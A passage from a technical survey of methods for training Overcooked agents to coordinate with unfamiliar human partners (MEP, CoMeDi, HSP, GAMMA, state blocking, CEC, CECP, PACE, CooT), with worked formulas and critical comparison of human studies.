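where r is the game's reward, α sets the size of the bonus, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Suppose there are two partners in the corridor. If both keep left, the average policy keeps left every time, and its entropy is 0. If one keeps left and the other right, the average is 50–50, and its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. The bonus therefore pushes the partners apart. When the final agent trains with them, MEP chooses the partners it has most trouble with more often.

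Two partners that both choose at random also average 50–50, so they receive the same 0.69 bonus without having different styles. Subtracting the average of the partners' individual entropies fixes this. The difference, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is still 0.69 for one partner who keeps left and one who keeps right, but 0 for two random ones. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) and *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) both use it to vary the style of 16 self-play partners, and still use checkpoints to vary their skill.

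In the study by Liang and colleagues, MEP scored nearly three times as much as fictitious co-play when playing with people in Counter Circuit, and nearly twice as much in Multi-strategy Counter.

Two partners can also choose different actions without having conventions that clash. They might walk along different paths to the same pot, for example. CoMeDi, introduced in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), therefore rewards incompatibility directly. It builds the population one partner at a time, and each new partner π tries to score well with a copy of itself and badly with an existing partner ρ:

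S(π, π) − α · S(π, ρ)

If the existing partner keeps left in the corridor and α is 0.5, a new partner that also keeps left scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while one that keeps right scores 1 − 0 = 1. The new partner therefore learns to keep right, which is the missing convention.

A partner can exploit this reward too, by learning to recognise strangers and sabotage the game with them. For instance, it might drop its onions as soon as the other cook makes an unfamiliar move. It then scores badly with strangers without having learned a new convention. CoMeDi counters this with mixed play, which puts the new partner into situations that arose in play with a stranger, then rewards it for playing well with its own copy from there. The partner cannot tell whether it is playing with the stranger or its copy, so sabotage lowers its own reward.

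CoMeDi's results with people depended heavily on the kitchen. In the study by Liang and colleagues, it scored about twice as much as fictitious co-play in Counter Circuit, and participants rated its coordination highly. But it scored less than fictitious co-play in Multi-strategy Counter, where none of its training partners had learned to make tomato soup. Liang and colleagues explain that CoMeDi's safeguard against sabotage keeps onion cooks and tomato cooks out of the same population, because they can ruin each other's soup beyond repair. The CoMeDi paper's tests with people covered only Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, so they could not have revealed this problem.

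Even when trained with a good population of partners, an agent can learn to cooperate with only some of them. Suppose there are four partners. One agent scores 10 with three of them and 0 with the fourth, while another scores 7 with each. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, so it selects the first agent, which averages 7.5, despite its failure with the fourth partner. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this problem cooperative incompatibility in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023).

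The COLE method adds new policies to the population and records how well each pair cooperates. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit, to estimate how much each policy contributes to good cooperation in different groups. It then trains the next policy as a best response to the population, with more weight on the policies that are hard to cooperate with. A simpler version replaces the Shapley value with each policy's average score.

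Li and colleagues tested COLE with 130 people, who rated how well they understood the agent, how much it contributed and how well they worked together. Each person also compared COLE with another agent. Participants favoured COLE on a range of these measures. The claims that COLE also achieves higher scores are based on games with unfamiliar agents and a human proxy.

### Partners with hidden preferences

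People do not always play for the highest score. Someone may enjoy chopping and hate washing up, and will do more of one than the other even when it slows the team down. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* builds partners with such preferences, in a method known as HSP. Each partner learns to maximise its own hidden reward, which adds up points for events in the kitchen:

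R = Σⱼ Cⱼ · (number of times event j occurs)

The coefficients C differ from partner to partner. Picking up an onion can be worth −5, 0 or 5 points, a tomato 0, 10 or 20, a dish 0 or 5, and a soup −5, 0 or 5. These four events alone allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 types of partner. A partner that loses points for touching onions will leave the pots to its teammate, and one that gains points for dishes will keep fetching them. The final agent trains with such partners for the normal team reward, so it has to adapt to their preferences.

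HSP answers the objection about checkpoints more directly than an entropy bonus does. A partner with a hidden preference can, as people often do, act skillfully and consistently without doing what is best for the team. However, the designer has to choose the events that preferences can be about, so a preference for keeping away from the other cook, for example, will not appear unless there is an event for it. Neither Liang and colleagues nor the 2026 study of state blocking had people play with HSP agents, so their results do not show how HSP compares with the other methods.

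### A generator of partners

Any fixed population leaves gaps between its members. If one partner always passes onions across the counter and another never does, the agent may not be ready for a person who sometimes does. Liang and colleagues fill these gaps with GAMMA, a method that learns from recorded games to generate new partners.

GAMMA uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder reads a game and summarises a player's style in 16 numbers, called z. The decoder receives z and the player's past observations and actions, and predicts the next action. Training increases

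Σ log p(a | z, past) − β · KL( q(z | game), standard normal )

where q is the encoder's estimate of z. The first term is behaviour cloning with the player's style as an additional input. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. It keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve, so that a randomly drawn z still produces sensible play.

Once the generator is ready, each training game starts with a new z, and the decoder plays as that partner while the final agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. The recordings can come from people or from a simulated population, which supplied 100,000 games in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

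A small amount of human data can then steer the generator. The researchers encode the human games, average the resulting values of z, and draw new partners from a bell curve centered on that average instead of zero. They also continue training the decoder on the human games. The generator learned the basics from simulated play, so the human data is needed mainly to show which styles are common.

The table gives average scores from the study with 80 people. "Direct" agents trained with the partners themselves, and "GAMMA" agents trained with a generator that had learned from those partners or from the same human data.

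| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct | GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter: direct | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human data | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP and human data | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

In the first row, the agent's score roughly doubled even though the generator learned from the same 24 partners. That is hard to explain unless the original population left large gaps. The CoMeDi row shows the limit of this approach, since a generator cannot produce a partner who makes tomato soup if its training data includes no tomato soup.

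Liang and colleagues overstate GAMMA's improvements when they describe them as consistent and significant. With MEP partners in Counter Circuit, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .64). With human data alone in the harder kitchen, GAMMA scored lower than the plain clone. They also say that the version with human data beat the strongest alternatives by 60 and 43 per cent, but in their table of scores it leads MEP by 20 per cent and the clone-trained agent by 9 per cent, and the second lead is not significant (p = .43).

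Comparing the two versions of GAMMA that learned from MEP partners isolates the effect of human data. Adding human data raised the score by 10.0 points in Counter Circuit (about 2.8 standard errors) and by 4.8 points in Multi-strategy Counter (about 1.2 standard errors). So a few dozen human games probably help, though the second difference may be chance. Even this may overstate the certainty, because the analysis probably treated repeated observations of the same person as independent. Some of the paper's p-values are below 10⁻⁶⁰, which 80 people could hardly produce by playing each agent once per kitchen.

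With so little data, the generator can also fit the recorded games too closely. In an earlier round of tests with people, the researchers continued training the entire generator, instead of only the decoder, on human games. The score in Multi-strategy Counter was 34 instead of 104, probably for this reason.

Participants described the agents trained with GAMMA as more adaptive and less frustrating than their direct counterparts. About half of the participants called themselves novices at Overcooked, and participants' scores improved over the session, so the agents also had to play with people who were still learning.

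### Blocking states

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners by making certain situations unattractive to them. The method picks a situation, or state, that has already occurred in training, and a partner loses points for getting close to it. If s is the next state and b the blocked one, the partner receives

r − α / (distance between s and b + ε)

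where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The partner still has to serve soup, so it looks for another way to do so. Blocking a position on the upper path, for example, teaches it to use the lower one. The result is a competent partner with an unusual habit, unlike a half-trained agent that has yet to learn the job.

Some states are essential, such as picking up a dish, and blocking them produces a useless partner. The method therefore estimates how much each block would lower the reward, ΔV, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−β · ΔV). At first β is 0, so all blocks are equally likely. It rises to 1 during training, when a block that lowers the reward by 3 points is about 5 per cent as likely as one that doesn't lower it.

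The partner is told which state it has to avoid, but the final agent is not. The agent trains for the normal reward, half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners. It also learns to predict its partner's next action, and its partners make some random moves. In Counter Circuit, agents from separate runs averaged 168 points together, compared with 38 for agents trained without the partners that avoid a state.

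Kang and colleagues tested seven methods with 40 people. Each person played 35 one-minute games, one with every method in all five standard kitchens, without knowing which method they had. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen, caused the fewest collisions per delivery and received the best ratings for teamwork. Averaged over the kitchens, the teams made the following number of deliveries per game:

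| Agent | Deliveries with people |
|---|---|
| State blocking | 2.9 |
| E3T | 2.6 |
| MEP | 2.1 |
| Fictitious co-play | 1.4 |
| GAMMA | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 1.2 |

E3T, the runner-up, needs no population of partners. It trains the agent with a copy of itself that makes 30 per cent of its moves at random, and the agent also learns to predict its partner's actions. Its result with people again suggests that simple randomness in the training partner can produce much of the improvement, although action prediction may account for part of it.

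State blocking's lead comes partly from tuning. Kang and colleagues chose the size of the penalty and the number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, but used one setting across all kitchens for each of the other methods. Some of those methods also seem to have trained badly. In Asymmetric Advantages, plain self-play agents scored 500 when paired with copies of themselves, while MEP agents scored 40, so these MEP agents are not a fair test of the idea behind the method.

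### Where the comparisons agree and disagree

In their tests with people, the groups led by Strouse, Li, Liang and Kang each found their own method to be the best, whether by score or by ratings. The older methods change places from one study to the next:

| Study with people | Scores, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues, five kitchens | Fictitious co-play; clone-trained agent and population play (no clear difference); self-play |
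| Liang and colleagues, Counter Circuit | GAMMA with human data; MEP; CoMeDi; clone-trained agent; fictitious co-play |
| Liang and colleagues, Multi-strategy Counter | GAMMA with human data; clone-trained agent; MEP; fictitious co-play; CoMeDi |
| Kang and colleagues, five kitchens | State blocking; E3T; MEP; fictitious co-play and GAMMA (equal); self-play |

Self-play came last in both studies that included it, which supports training with varied partners. MEP beat fictitious co-play in both studies that compared them, so rewarding differences between partners seems to improve on varying only the seed and the amount of training. Results for the other comparisons conflict. Fictitious co-play beat the clone-trained agent in Strouse and colleagues' study but lost to it in Liang and colleagues' study. GAMMA doubled fictitious co-play's score in one study but only matched it in another.

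Much of this probably comes from how each group rebuilt the other groups' methods. Strouse and colleagues trained the fictitious co-play agent for a billion steps with partners from 32 seeds. Liang and colleagues used 100 million steps and 8 seeds, and Kang and colleagues used 30 million steps and 10 seeds. The kitchens also differ, and Liang and colleagues chose the two hardest. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses fictitious co-play, MEP and CoMeDi as baselines, so its comparisons also depend on how well its versions were trained.

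Simulated tests also cannot establish how the methods rank with people. In Kang and colleagues' cross-play tests, fictitious co-play averaged 224 points across the five kitchens, compared with 126 for E3T and 108 for MEP. But with people, fictitious co-play made the fewest deliveries of the three.

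## Training across many different tasks

Most of the agents in the previous section learned to play in a single kitchen, where an agent can succeed by memorising a routine, such as walking to the third square from the left and pressing "interact". The routine fails when a partner is in the way or a pot is somewhere else. No fixed routine works across thousands of different kitchens, so an agent trained on them has to learn what the job requires: onions go into a pot, soup needs a dish, and two cooks cannot stand on the same square. These requirements are the same with every partner, so an agent that has learned them might cooperate better with strangers, even if it has only practised with itself. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training on many kitchens for this reason.

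*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (2021), an early study with people, kept the robot's program the same and changed only the layout. This greatly changed how the robot and the person divided the work and how smoothly they worked together.

### Self-play in ever-changing kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with a method they call cross-environment cooperation (CEC). The agent trains by ordinary self-play, but in many different layouts.

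CEC was first tested in a small game. Two players start on opposite sides of a five-by-five grid and earn points while standing on different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both players. Self-play agents settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down" and fail with agents that learned the opposite. Fictitious co-play agents can respond to either choice, but they fail when the squares move. The CEC agents trained with randomly placed starting points and green squares, and never saw the fixed version. In that version, they earned 0.931 of the maximum with unfamiliar partners. A perfect player would earn 0.955, because it takes three steps to reach a square.

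To do the same in Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates kitchens. It keeps the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and removes everything else. It then places two sets of onions, dishes, pots and serving areas at random, with at least one set within reach, and rotates about half the kitchens by 90 degrees. This can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The program rejects any kitchen whose objects are in the same places as in a standard one, so the five standard kitchens can still be used for testing. However, these are only partly new to the agent, because it has trained in kitchens with the same walls.

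Every method used 3 billion training steps. In cross-play on the five standard kitchens, CEC agents averaged 130.51 points, more than agents trained in those kitchens by self-play, fictitious co-play or E3T, which trains an agent with a partly random copy of itself. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero.

Another 100 million steps of self-play in one standard kitchen raised CEC's cross-play score there but lowered its scores in the generated kitchens, as the agent started to specialise again.

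Jha and colleagues also tried varying the partner and the layout together by making half the training partner's moves random, as E3T does. The average in the standard kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. They suspect that so much variation requires a larger network and longer training.

### Lower scores but better ratings

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people through Prolific, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring. Each person played 200-step games with the agents in random order and rated each agent on seven questions, such as whether it adapted to them and whether it got in their way.

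When paired with people, CEC scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play (p < .001), even though it had trained in neither kitchen and fictitious co-play had trained in both. E3T, which had also trained in both, scored higher than CEC. But people rated CEC better than E3T, and found it the most adaptive, most consistent and least frustrating agent. The statistical support for CEC's better ratings comes from its fine-tuned version, whose overall ratings were significantly better than E3T's (p < .01).

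The recordings partly explain this. CEC agents collided with people less often than any other agent and tended to get out of the way. Stepping aside takes time that the agent could have spent cooking. An agent that goes along with a person's plan also serves fewer soups when the plan is poor. For example, if someone carries every onion the long way round in Counter Circuit, a partner that goes along with this will score lower than one that takes over most of the work.

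E3T's training in the two kitchens probably explains some of its lead, but probably not all of it, because the fine-tuned CEC agents had also trained there and still scored lower. Jha and colleagues think that CEC learned a general habit of avoiding collisions because this is useful in almost any kitchen. They did not test this directly, for instance by making a CEC agent give way less often and asking people to rate it again.

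### Another group's results

Kang and colleagues retrained CEC for comparison with their own method, state blocking, and obtained much weaker results. The table gives average scores between agents.

| Kitchen | CEC with itself | CEC in cross-play | Fictitious co-play in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 82 | 52 | 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 203 | 175 | 166 |
| Cramped Room | 221 | 219 | 227 |
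| Forced Coordination | 112 | 81 | 140 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 283 | 251 | 479 |

Fictitious co-play did better than CEC in four of the five kitchens, which contradicts Jha and colleagues' cross-play results. CEC's main problem was that it was not very good at cooking in these kitchens, even with itself. In Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 283 with itself, while self-play agents trained in that kitchen scored 500 with themselves. Clashing conventions were a smaller problem, since CEC lost at most 32 points when its partner was a stranger.

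Kang and colleagues used the published CEC code and trained for the full 3 billion steps. Their settings list five "procedural environments", which could refer to either the five sets of walls in the original program or a much narrower range of training kitchens. Jha and colleagues report that CEC was still improving when their training stopped, so its scores may depend heavily on the details of training.

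On Kang and colleagues' computers, training CEC took 44 hours, compared with about 16 hours to train fictitious co-play agents for all five kitchens. But one CEC agent can play in any kitchen, while fictitious co-play needs roughly three more hours of training for each new kitchen. At that rate, CEC takes less total training time once there are about 14 kitchens or more.

The method also needs a simulator whose layout can change. State blocking does not, because making a partner avoid certain situations has a similar effect to altering the kitchen. Kang and colleagues call the resulting settings "virtual environments".

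### Conventions that work in every layout

New layouts make some conventions useless, but not all of them. A rule such as "use the pot in the top corner" fails when the pot moves, but "keep left" works in every corridor. An agent could therefore practise in any number of corridors and still collide with another agent that had learned to keep right. Shuffling the colours in Hanabi likewise cannot remove a code that treats all colours alike.

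*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found this problem in a foraging game. Two players move around a grid with two goals and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers trained agents with the goals in many different places, then tested them with new goal positions and new partners. CEC agents did well in new positions with a familiar partner, but their scores fell with a new one. Each agent had apparently learned its own way of choosing between the goals, which it could use wherever they were.

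The same thing happened in Overcooked. When the researchers compared several CEC agents in identical situations, some agents carrying an onion in one corner of Coordination Ring set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. The same kind of clash made people bump into the self-play agents of Carroll and colleagues, and practice in a huge number of kitchens had not removed it.

Results from Jha and colleagues' grid game had already suggested this. When they added a second pair of squares that earned the same reward, the number of equally good solutions doubled from two to four, and CEC's score with strangers in the fixed layout fell from 0.931 to 0.404. CEC still scored higher than population-based training, which scored 0.251, but it earned less than half of the possible reward.

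### Varying partners and layouts together

The researchers behind the foraging experiment therefore combined both kinds of variety in a method called cross-environment co-play, or CECP. Let S(π, ρ; m) be the average score of an agent π and a partner ρ in layout m. The three approaches maximise the following averages:

| What varies in training | What the agent maximises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | E over ρ of S(π, ρ; m), with m fixed | Fictitious co-play |
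| Layouts | E over m of S(π, π; m) | CEC |
| Partners and layouts | E over m and ρ of S(π, ρ; m) | CECP |

The training in the first row doesn't require the agent to learn to handle a new kitchen, and the training in the second doesn't require it to learn to work with a partner who follows a different convention. The training in the third requires it to learn both.

CECP has two stages. First, several agents train separately by self-play in generated kitchens, as in CEC. The researchers freeze an early, a middle and a late version of each of six of these agents. In the second stage, a new agent trains with the frozen partners, also in generated kitchens. This is fictitious co-play with partners that can cook in many different kitchens. Separately trained CEC agents have clashing habits, which makes them useful training partners for the new agent.

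In the foraging game, CECP was the only method that did well when both the goals and the partner were new. CEC scored about half as much. Self-play and fictitious co-play agents failed whenever the goals moved.

### Why predicting the next state means predicting the partner

Jha and colleagues had failed to combine the two kinds of variety, so CECP adds a second task to help the agent learn. At every step, the agent predicts what the game will look like one step later. Its network first summarises everything it has seen so far in a set of numbers, z. From z and its own next action a, it estimates the probability of each possible next state s′. The prediction loss is

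L = −log p(s′ | z, a)

averaged over training, and the agent maximises its average score minus λL, where λ sets the weight of the prediction task.

In Overcooked, the present state and the two cooks' actions determine the next state. The agent knows the present state and its own action, so once it has learned the rules of the kitchen, it only has to predict what the partner will do. Suppose the partner is standing at a pot with the third onion, and then puts it in. If the agent gave that next state a 90 per cent chance, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. If it gave it 50 per cent, the loss is about 0.69. The agent can reduce this loss only by learning to predict its partner's actions. The part of the network that chooses the agent's actions uses the same z, so it can use whatever z contains about the partner.

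CECP's cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task. The trained agents predicted people's movements better than chance, and did so more accurately in games that went well. The researchers could also tell from z whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late version, and their estimate improved during the game. In games with people, the results of the same test matched players' self-reported Overcooked experience only loosely.

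The agent uses this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions and the nearer pot on the right holds one. With a well-trained partner, the CECP agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot, so that at least one soup gets cooked.

However, prediction may not be necessary for this kind of knowledge. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* trained Overcooked agents with varied partners and no extra task, and the agents still learned to represent their partners' abilities. The CECP researchers could not recover a partner's training stage from a CEC agent's network, but CEC lacks both varied partners and the prediction task, and either absence could explain the result.

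### The study with 73 people

The CECP team recruited 73 people through Prolific and assigned each of them to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. After a tutorial, everyone played one 200-step game with an agent trained by each of six methods, in random order: fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC and CECP. (PACE gives an agent an extra reward for identifying its partner.) For each game, the researchers drew one of eight separately trained agents, so the result does not depend on a single training run.

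CECP scored significantly higher than each of the other five methods across the two kitchens, according to two-sided t-tests. The paper shows the average scores only in a chart. People also rated CECP as the most adaptive agent, and as less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the others. The researchers analyzed these ratings with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare each person's ratings of two agents.

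CECP did better than the fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE agents, even though they had trained in the two test kitchens and the researchers had kept both kitchens out of CEC's and CECP's training. But CECP's training kitchens came from Jha and colleagues' program, so it had practised in kitchens with the same walls and the objects in different places. The study shows that an agent can handle a rearranged kitchen with a new person, but it did not test a kitchen with an unfamiliar floor plan.

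CECP's partners varied less than fictitious co-play's in these two kitchens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the partners' choices differed, was 0.245 in Coordination Ring and 0.334 in Counter Circuit for CECP, compared with 0.384 and 0.377 for fictitious co-play. CECP's advantage over fictitious co-play with people therefore probably came from the varied layouts, the prediction task or both. The study cannot separate the two because no version of CECP without the prediction task played with people.

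The study does not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people in the same two kitchens in 2025 and came second in Kang and colleagues' study with people. The paper claims state-of-the-art results "under our evaluation protocol", but without E3T it is unclear whether CECP would beat the strongest earlier agent.

### Choosing which layouts to practise

CEC and CECP draw layouts at random, so an agent may spend much of its training in kitchens it has already mastered. A curriculum instead chooses layouts based on how the agent is doing. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) generated 6,000 small kitchens and looked for the combinations of kitchen and partner that were hardest for the agent.

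The partners are frozen earlier versions of the agent. For each partner, the program keeps a list of up to 1,000 kitchens where it and the agent scored worst together. The program picks the partner with the lowest score on its list, then either replays a kitchen from that list or tries one at random. When replaying, it more often picks kitchens with low scores and those the agent has not played for a while. The agent learns only from the replayed kitchens, and the program uses the random ones to update the lists.

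Most earlier curriculum methods choose layouts by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's actual score. Suppose an agent scores 150 out of a possible 200 in one kitchen and 20 out of a possible 40 in another. Regret is 50 in the first and 20 in the second, so a regret-based method chooses the first. The method of You et al. chooses the second because the agent's score is lower there.

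This example also shows a weakness of choosing by score, since the agent has more to gain in the first kitchen. You et al. concede that their method can select combinations too difficult to learn from. In their experiments it still worked better than choosing by regret, perhaps because nobody knows the best possible score in a new kitchen, so the program has to estimate regret. The regret-based method they tested for comparison gradually filled its lists with easy kitchens.

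A method that favours kitchens with low scores would keep returning the agent to impossible ones, so You and colleagues check that the cooks can reach everything they need. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) had earlier introduced a test of cooperation with new partners in unfamiliar kitchens, also using automatic selection of layouts. Jha and colleagues point out that its generator could produce impossible kitchens, and that agents trained with it cooperated poorly with new partners.

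You et al. tested their curriculum with both a human proxy and real people. With the proxy, agents trained on the curriculum scored higher in all five test kitchens than agents trained with three other ways of choosing layouts, including random choice. Twenty participants from the local student community then played with all four types of agent. The curriculum agent had the highest average score in every kitchen except the hardest, and people ranked it first for collaboration and as their preferred partner. In the hardest kitchen, they had no clear favourite.

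The evidence that the curriculum helps people is preliminary, because the study had only 20 participants and no significance tests for these results. Some of the difference may also come from the training partners, since the random-choice agents trained only with copies of themselves, while the curriculum agents also trained with their earlier versions. You et al. say that an agent's past versions offer little variety as partners. No participant played with an agent that combined the curriculum with separately trained partners like those in CECP.

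## Adapting to the partner and influencing the partner during play

An agent can do reasonably well with many partners without telling them apart. Suppose some people in a kitchen are fillers, who mostly carry onions to the pots, and others are servers, who mostly fetch dishes and deliver soup. If the agent does a little of every job, the team serves eight soups a game with either kind of partner. If the agent only fills pots, the team serves ten with a server but four with a filler, because nobody delivers the soup in time. When fillers and servers are equally common, the agent that only fills pots averages seven, so doing a little of every job is better.

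Such an agent is robust, but it never serves ten soups. To serve ten with both kinds of partner, an agent has to be adaptive, which means working out which kind of partner it has and choosing its own job accordingly. Training with varied partners can produce either a robust agent or an adaptive one.

### A belief about the partner

A belief gives each type of partner a probability, and Bayes' rule updates it after every action the partner takes. Let b(k) be the current probability that the partner is of type k, and let ρₖ(a | s) be the probability that this type takes action a in situation s. After the partner takes action a, the new probability is

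b′(k) = b(k) · ρₖ(a | s) / Σⱼ b(j) · ρⱼ(a | s)

where the sum runs over all the types and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a server fetches a dish 70 per cent of the time and an onion 30 per cent, while a filler fetches a dish 20 per cent of the time and an onion 80 per cent. The agent starts with a belief of 50 per cent in each, and the partner fetches a dish. The probability of a server becomes

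0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 0.78

The strategy of only filling pots now averages 0.78 × 10 + 0.22 × 4 ≈ 8.7 soups, which is more than eight. The table continues the example.

| Partner's latest action | Belief in a server | Expected soups if the agent only fills pots |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 7.0 |
| Fetches a dish | 78% | 8.7 |
| Fetches another dish | 92% | 9.5 |
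| Fetches an onion | 82% | 8.9 |

The rule can only choose among the types on its list, so if a person fits none of them, the belief will still settle on the closest one. The rule also assumes that a partner's type never changes. If a partner fetches ten dishes in a row and then switches to onions for good, they must fetch 13 onions before the agent rates a filler as more likely. An agent that plays with people therefore needs some way to discount old evidence.

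### A reward for identifying the partner

A partner may be out of sight or do nothing informative, and then the agent has to go looking for evidence. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, introduced PACE, which rewards an agent for doing this during training. Part of its network, the identifier, reads the record of recent games and gives each training partner a probability of being the current one. If the partner is actually number i, the agent receives

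r + c · h(i)

at each step, where r is the game's reward and h(i) is the probability that the identifier gives to the right partner. With 18 equally likely partners, an agent that has found out nothing gets a bonus of about 0.06c. If it sees something that raises the probability to 70 per cent, the bonus rises to 0.7c. The weight c falls to zero during training, so in the end the agent learns only from the game's reward. It receives no bonus with a new partner, because the right answer is unknown, but it can keep the habit of looking.

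PACE was tested in an Overcooked kitchen with nine recipes. The agent prepares dishes on one side of a counter, and its partner delivers them from the other side but touches only the ingredients and dishes it prefers. A wall hides part of the kitchen, so the agent has to walk around it to see what the partner is doing, which earns no points. Over five games with each new partner, PACE succeeded about 55 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 10 per cent for the other methods. Without the bonus, it succeeded 17 per cent of the time and stopped visiting the hidden area.

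When the partner changed after five games, the agent detected the change from its rewards, cleared its record and started again. Its success rate over the ten games was 44 per cent. All these partners followed hand-written rules, and no people took part.

In the standard kitchens, where nothing is hidden, an agent has less to gain from looking around, and PACE scored lower than CECP when playing with people.

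### Reading the last five games

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, trained a coordination transformer to adapt to a partner by reading their recent games together. A transformer is the type of neural network used in language models. The 36 training partners have hidden preferences, as in HSP, and for each one the researchers trained a best response. They then trained the transformer to minimise

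−log p(a* | s, C)

Here C is a record of five games between one partner and its best response, s is a situation drawn separately, and a* is the action the best response would take in s. Because s does not continue any of the five games, the transformer has to infer from them how this partner plays.

If the transformer predicted perfectly, it would give each action the probability

Σₖ b(k) · BR(ρₖ)(a | s)

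which is the average of the best responses, weighted by the belief that the five games justify. It would therefore perform Bayes' rule without a written list of types. However, this average is not always the best choice under uncertainty. With a 78 per cent belief in a server, the transformer would act like a pot filler 78 per cent of the time and like a deliverer 22 per cent. It would do a little of everything only if that were the best response to some training partner.

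The agent starts with an empty record for each new partner. It adds each finished game and eventually drops the oldest, while the network stays the same. Scores with simulated partners rose over roughly the first 15 games. Keeping more than five games in the record lowered scores, and Wang and colleagues suggest this was because older games no longer described the partner's current behaviour. After a sudden change of partner, the agent needed at most six games to recover.

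Across five Overcooked layouts, CooT averaged 69 points with unfamiliar simulated partners, compared with 56 for HSP and 36 for PACE. The researchers suggest that PACE scored lower because it has to match a new partner to one from its training.

Thirty-six people then played in Coordination Ring. Each played eight games in a row with each of four agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. The behaviour-cloning agent in this study imitated the best-response agents instead of people.

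| Agent | Average score | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Chosen as best partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 ± 9.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 people |
| MEP | 53.0 ± 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 people |
| Behaviour cloning | 51.0 ± 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 people |
| HSP | 40.5 ± 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 people |

Half the participants chose CooT. If all four agents had been equally popular, a result this uneven would occur in about one in 200 studies. CooT's lead in score is less certain. If the ± values are standard errors, it scored only about one standard error higher than MEP.

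The behaviour-cloning agent is the most useful comparison because it learned from the same kind of best-response play as CooT but did not read earlier games. People rated it much lower than CooT, which suggests that reading earlier games helped. But participants rated MEP almost as adaptive as CooT, although MEP carries nothing over from one game to the next. In simulated tests in the same kitchen, CooT scored slightly lower than both MEP and HSP, so these tests did not predict the result with people.

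### People adapt too

A person also forms a belief about the agent and changes their behaviour to suit it. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) tracked this over 20 games in Cramped Room. After exclusions, they had 18 pairs of people and 23 people who each played with a self-play agent. Everyone kept the same partner throughout.

The pairs of people improved steadily, but teams of a person and an agent showed no significant change in score. The people in these teams still made a larger share of the deliveries over time, leaving more of the other work to the agent.

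McDonald and Gonzalez think people kept learning, but that this hardly affected the score because the agent could do most of the job alone. Another possibility is that two people can both learn and develop a plan together, while a fixed agent cannot learn its part in a new one. The study does not separate these explanations. The researchers recruited the two groups separately and present the experiment as a demonstration of their software, so the comparison is only suggestive.

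The result is also relevant to Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that people learn to work around a self-play agent's quirks. If people kept learning over many games, their scores with the agent should have risen, but they did not, at least in the simplest kitchen. People may, however, have made most of their adjustments within the first game.

Most studies of people working with AI give participants little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 studies, mostly of people who made decisions with AI advice. Only ten told participants in some conditions whether their answers were right, and the typical study had no practice trials. Human–AI teams tended to do better when people received this feedback, but the evidence was tentative, and no study had tested the effect by experimentally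 comparing feedback with no feedback. Overcooked players get feedback that many advice studies leave out, because they see whether their deliveries succeed or fail.

### Learning to influence people from recorded play

If people respond to what an agent does, the agent can choose actions that lead them to a better plan. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this from recordings of people playing together, without a simulator or practice with people. The recordings did not need to contain a successful example of the influence the agent learned.

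Suppose a soup earns 40 points if the person delivers it and 20 if the agent does. In one recording, a player changes their mind and puts a dish on the counter near their partner. In another, a player notices a dish nearby, picks it up and delivers a soup. Nobody has deliberately passed a dish, but the algorithm can join the two events. It estimates the value of an action by

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

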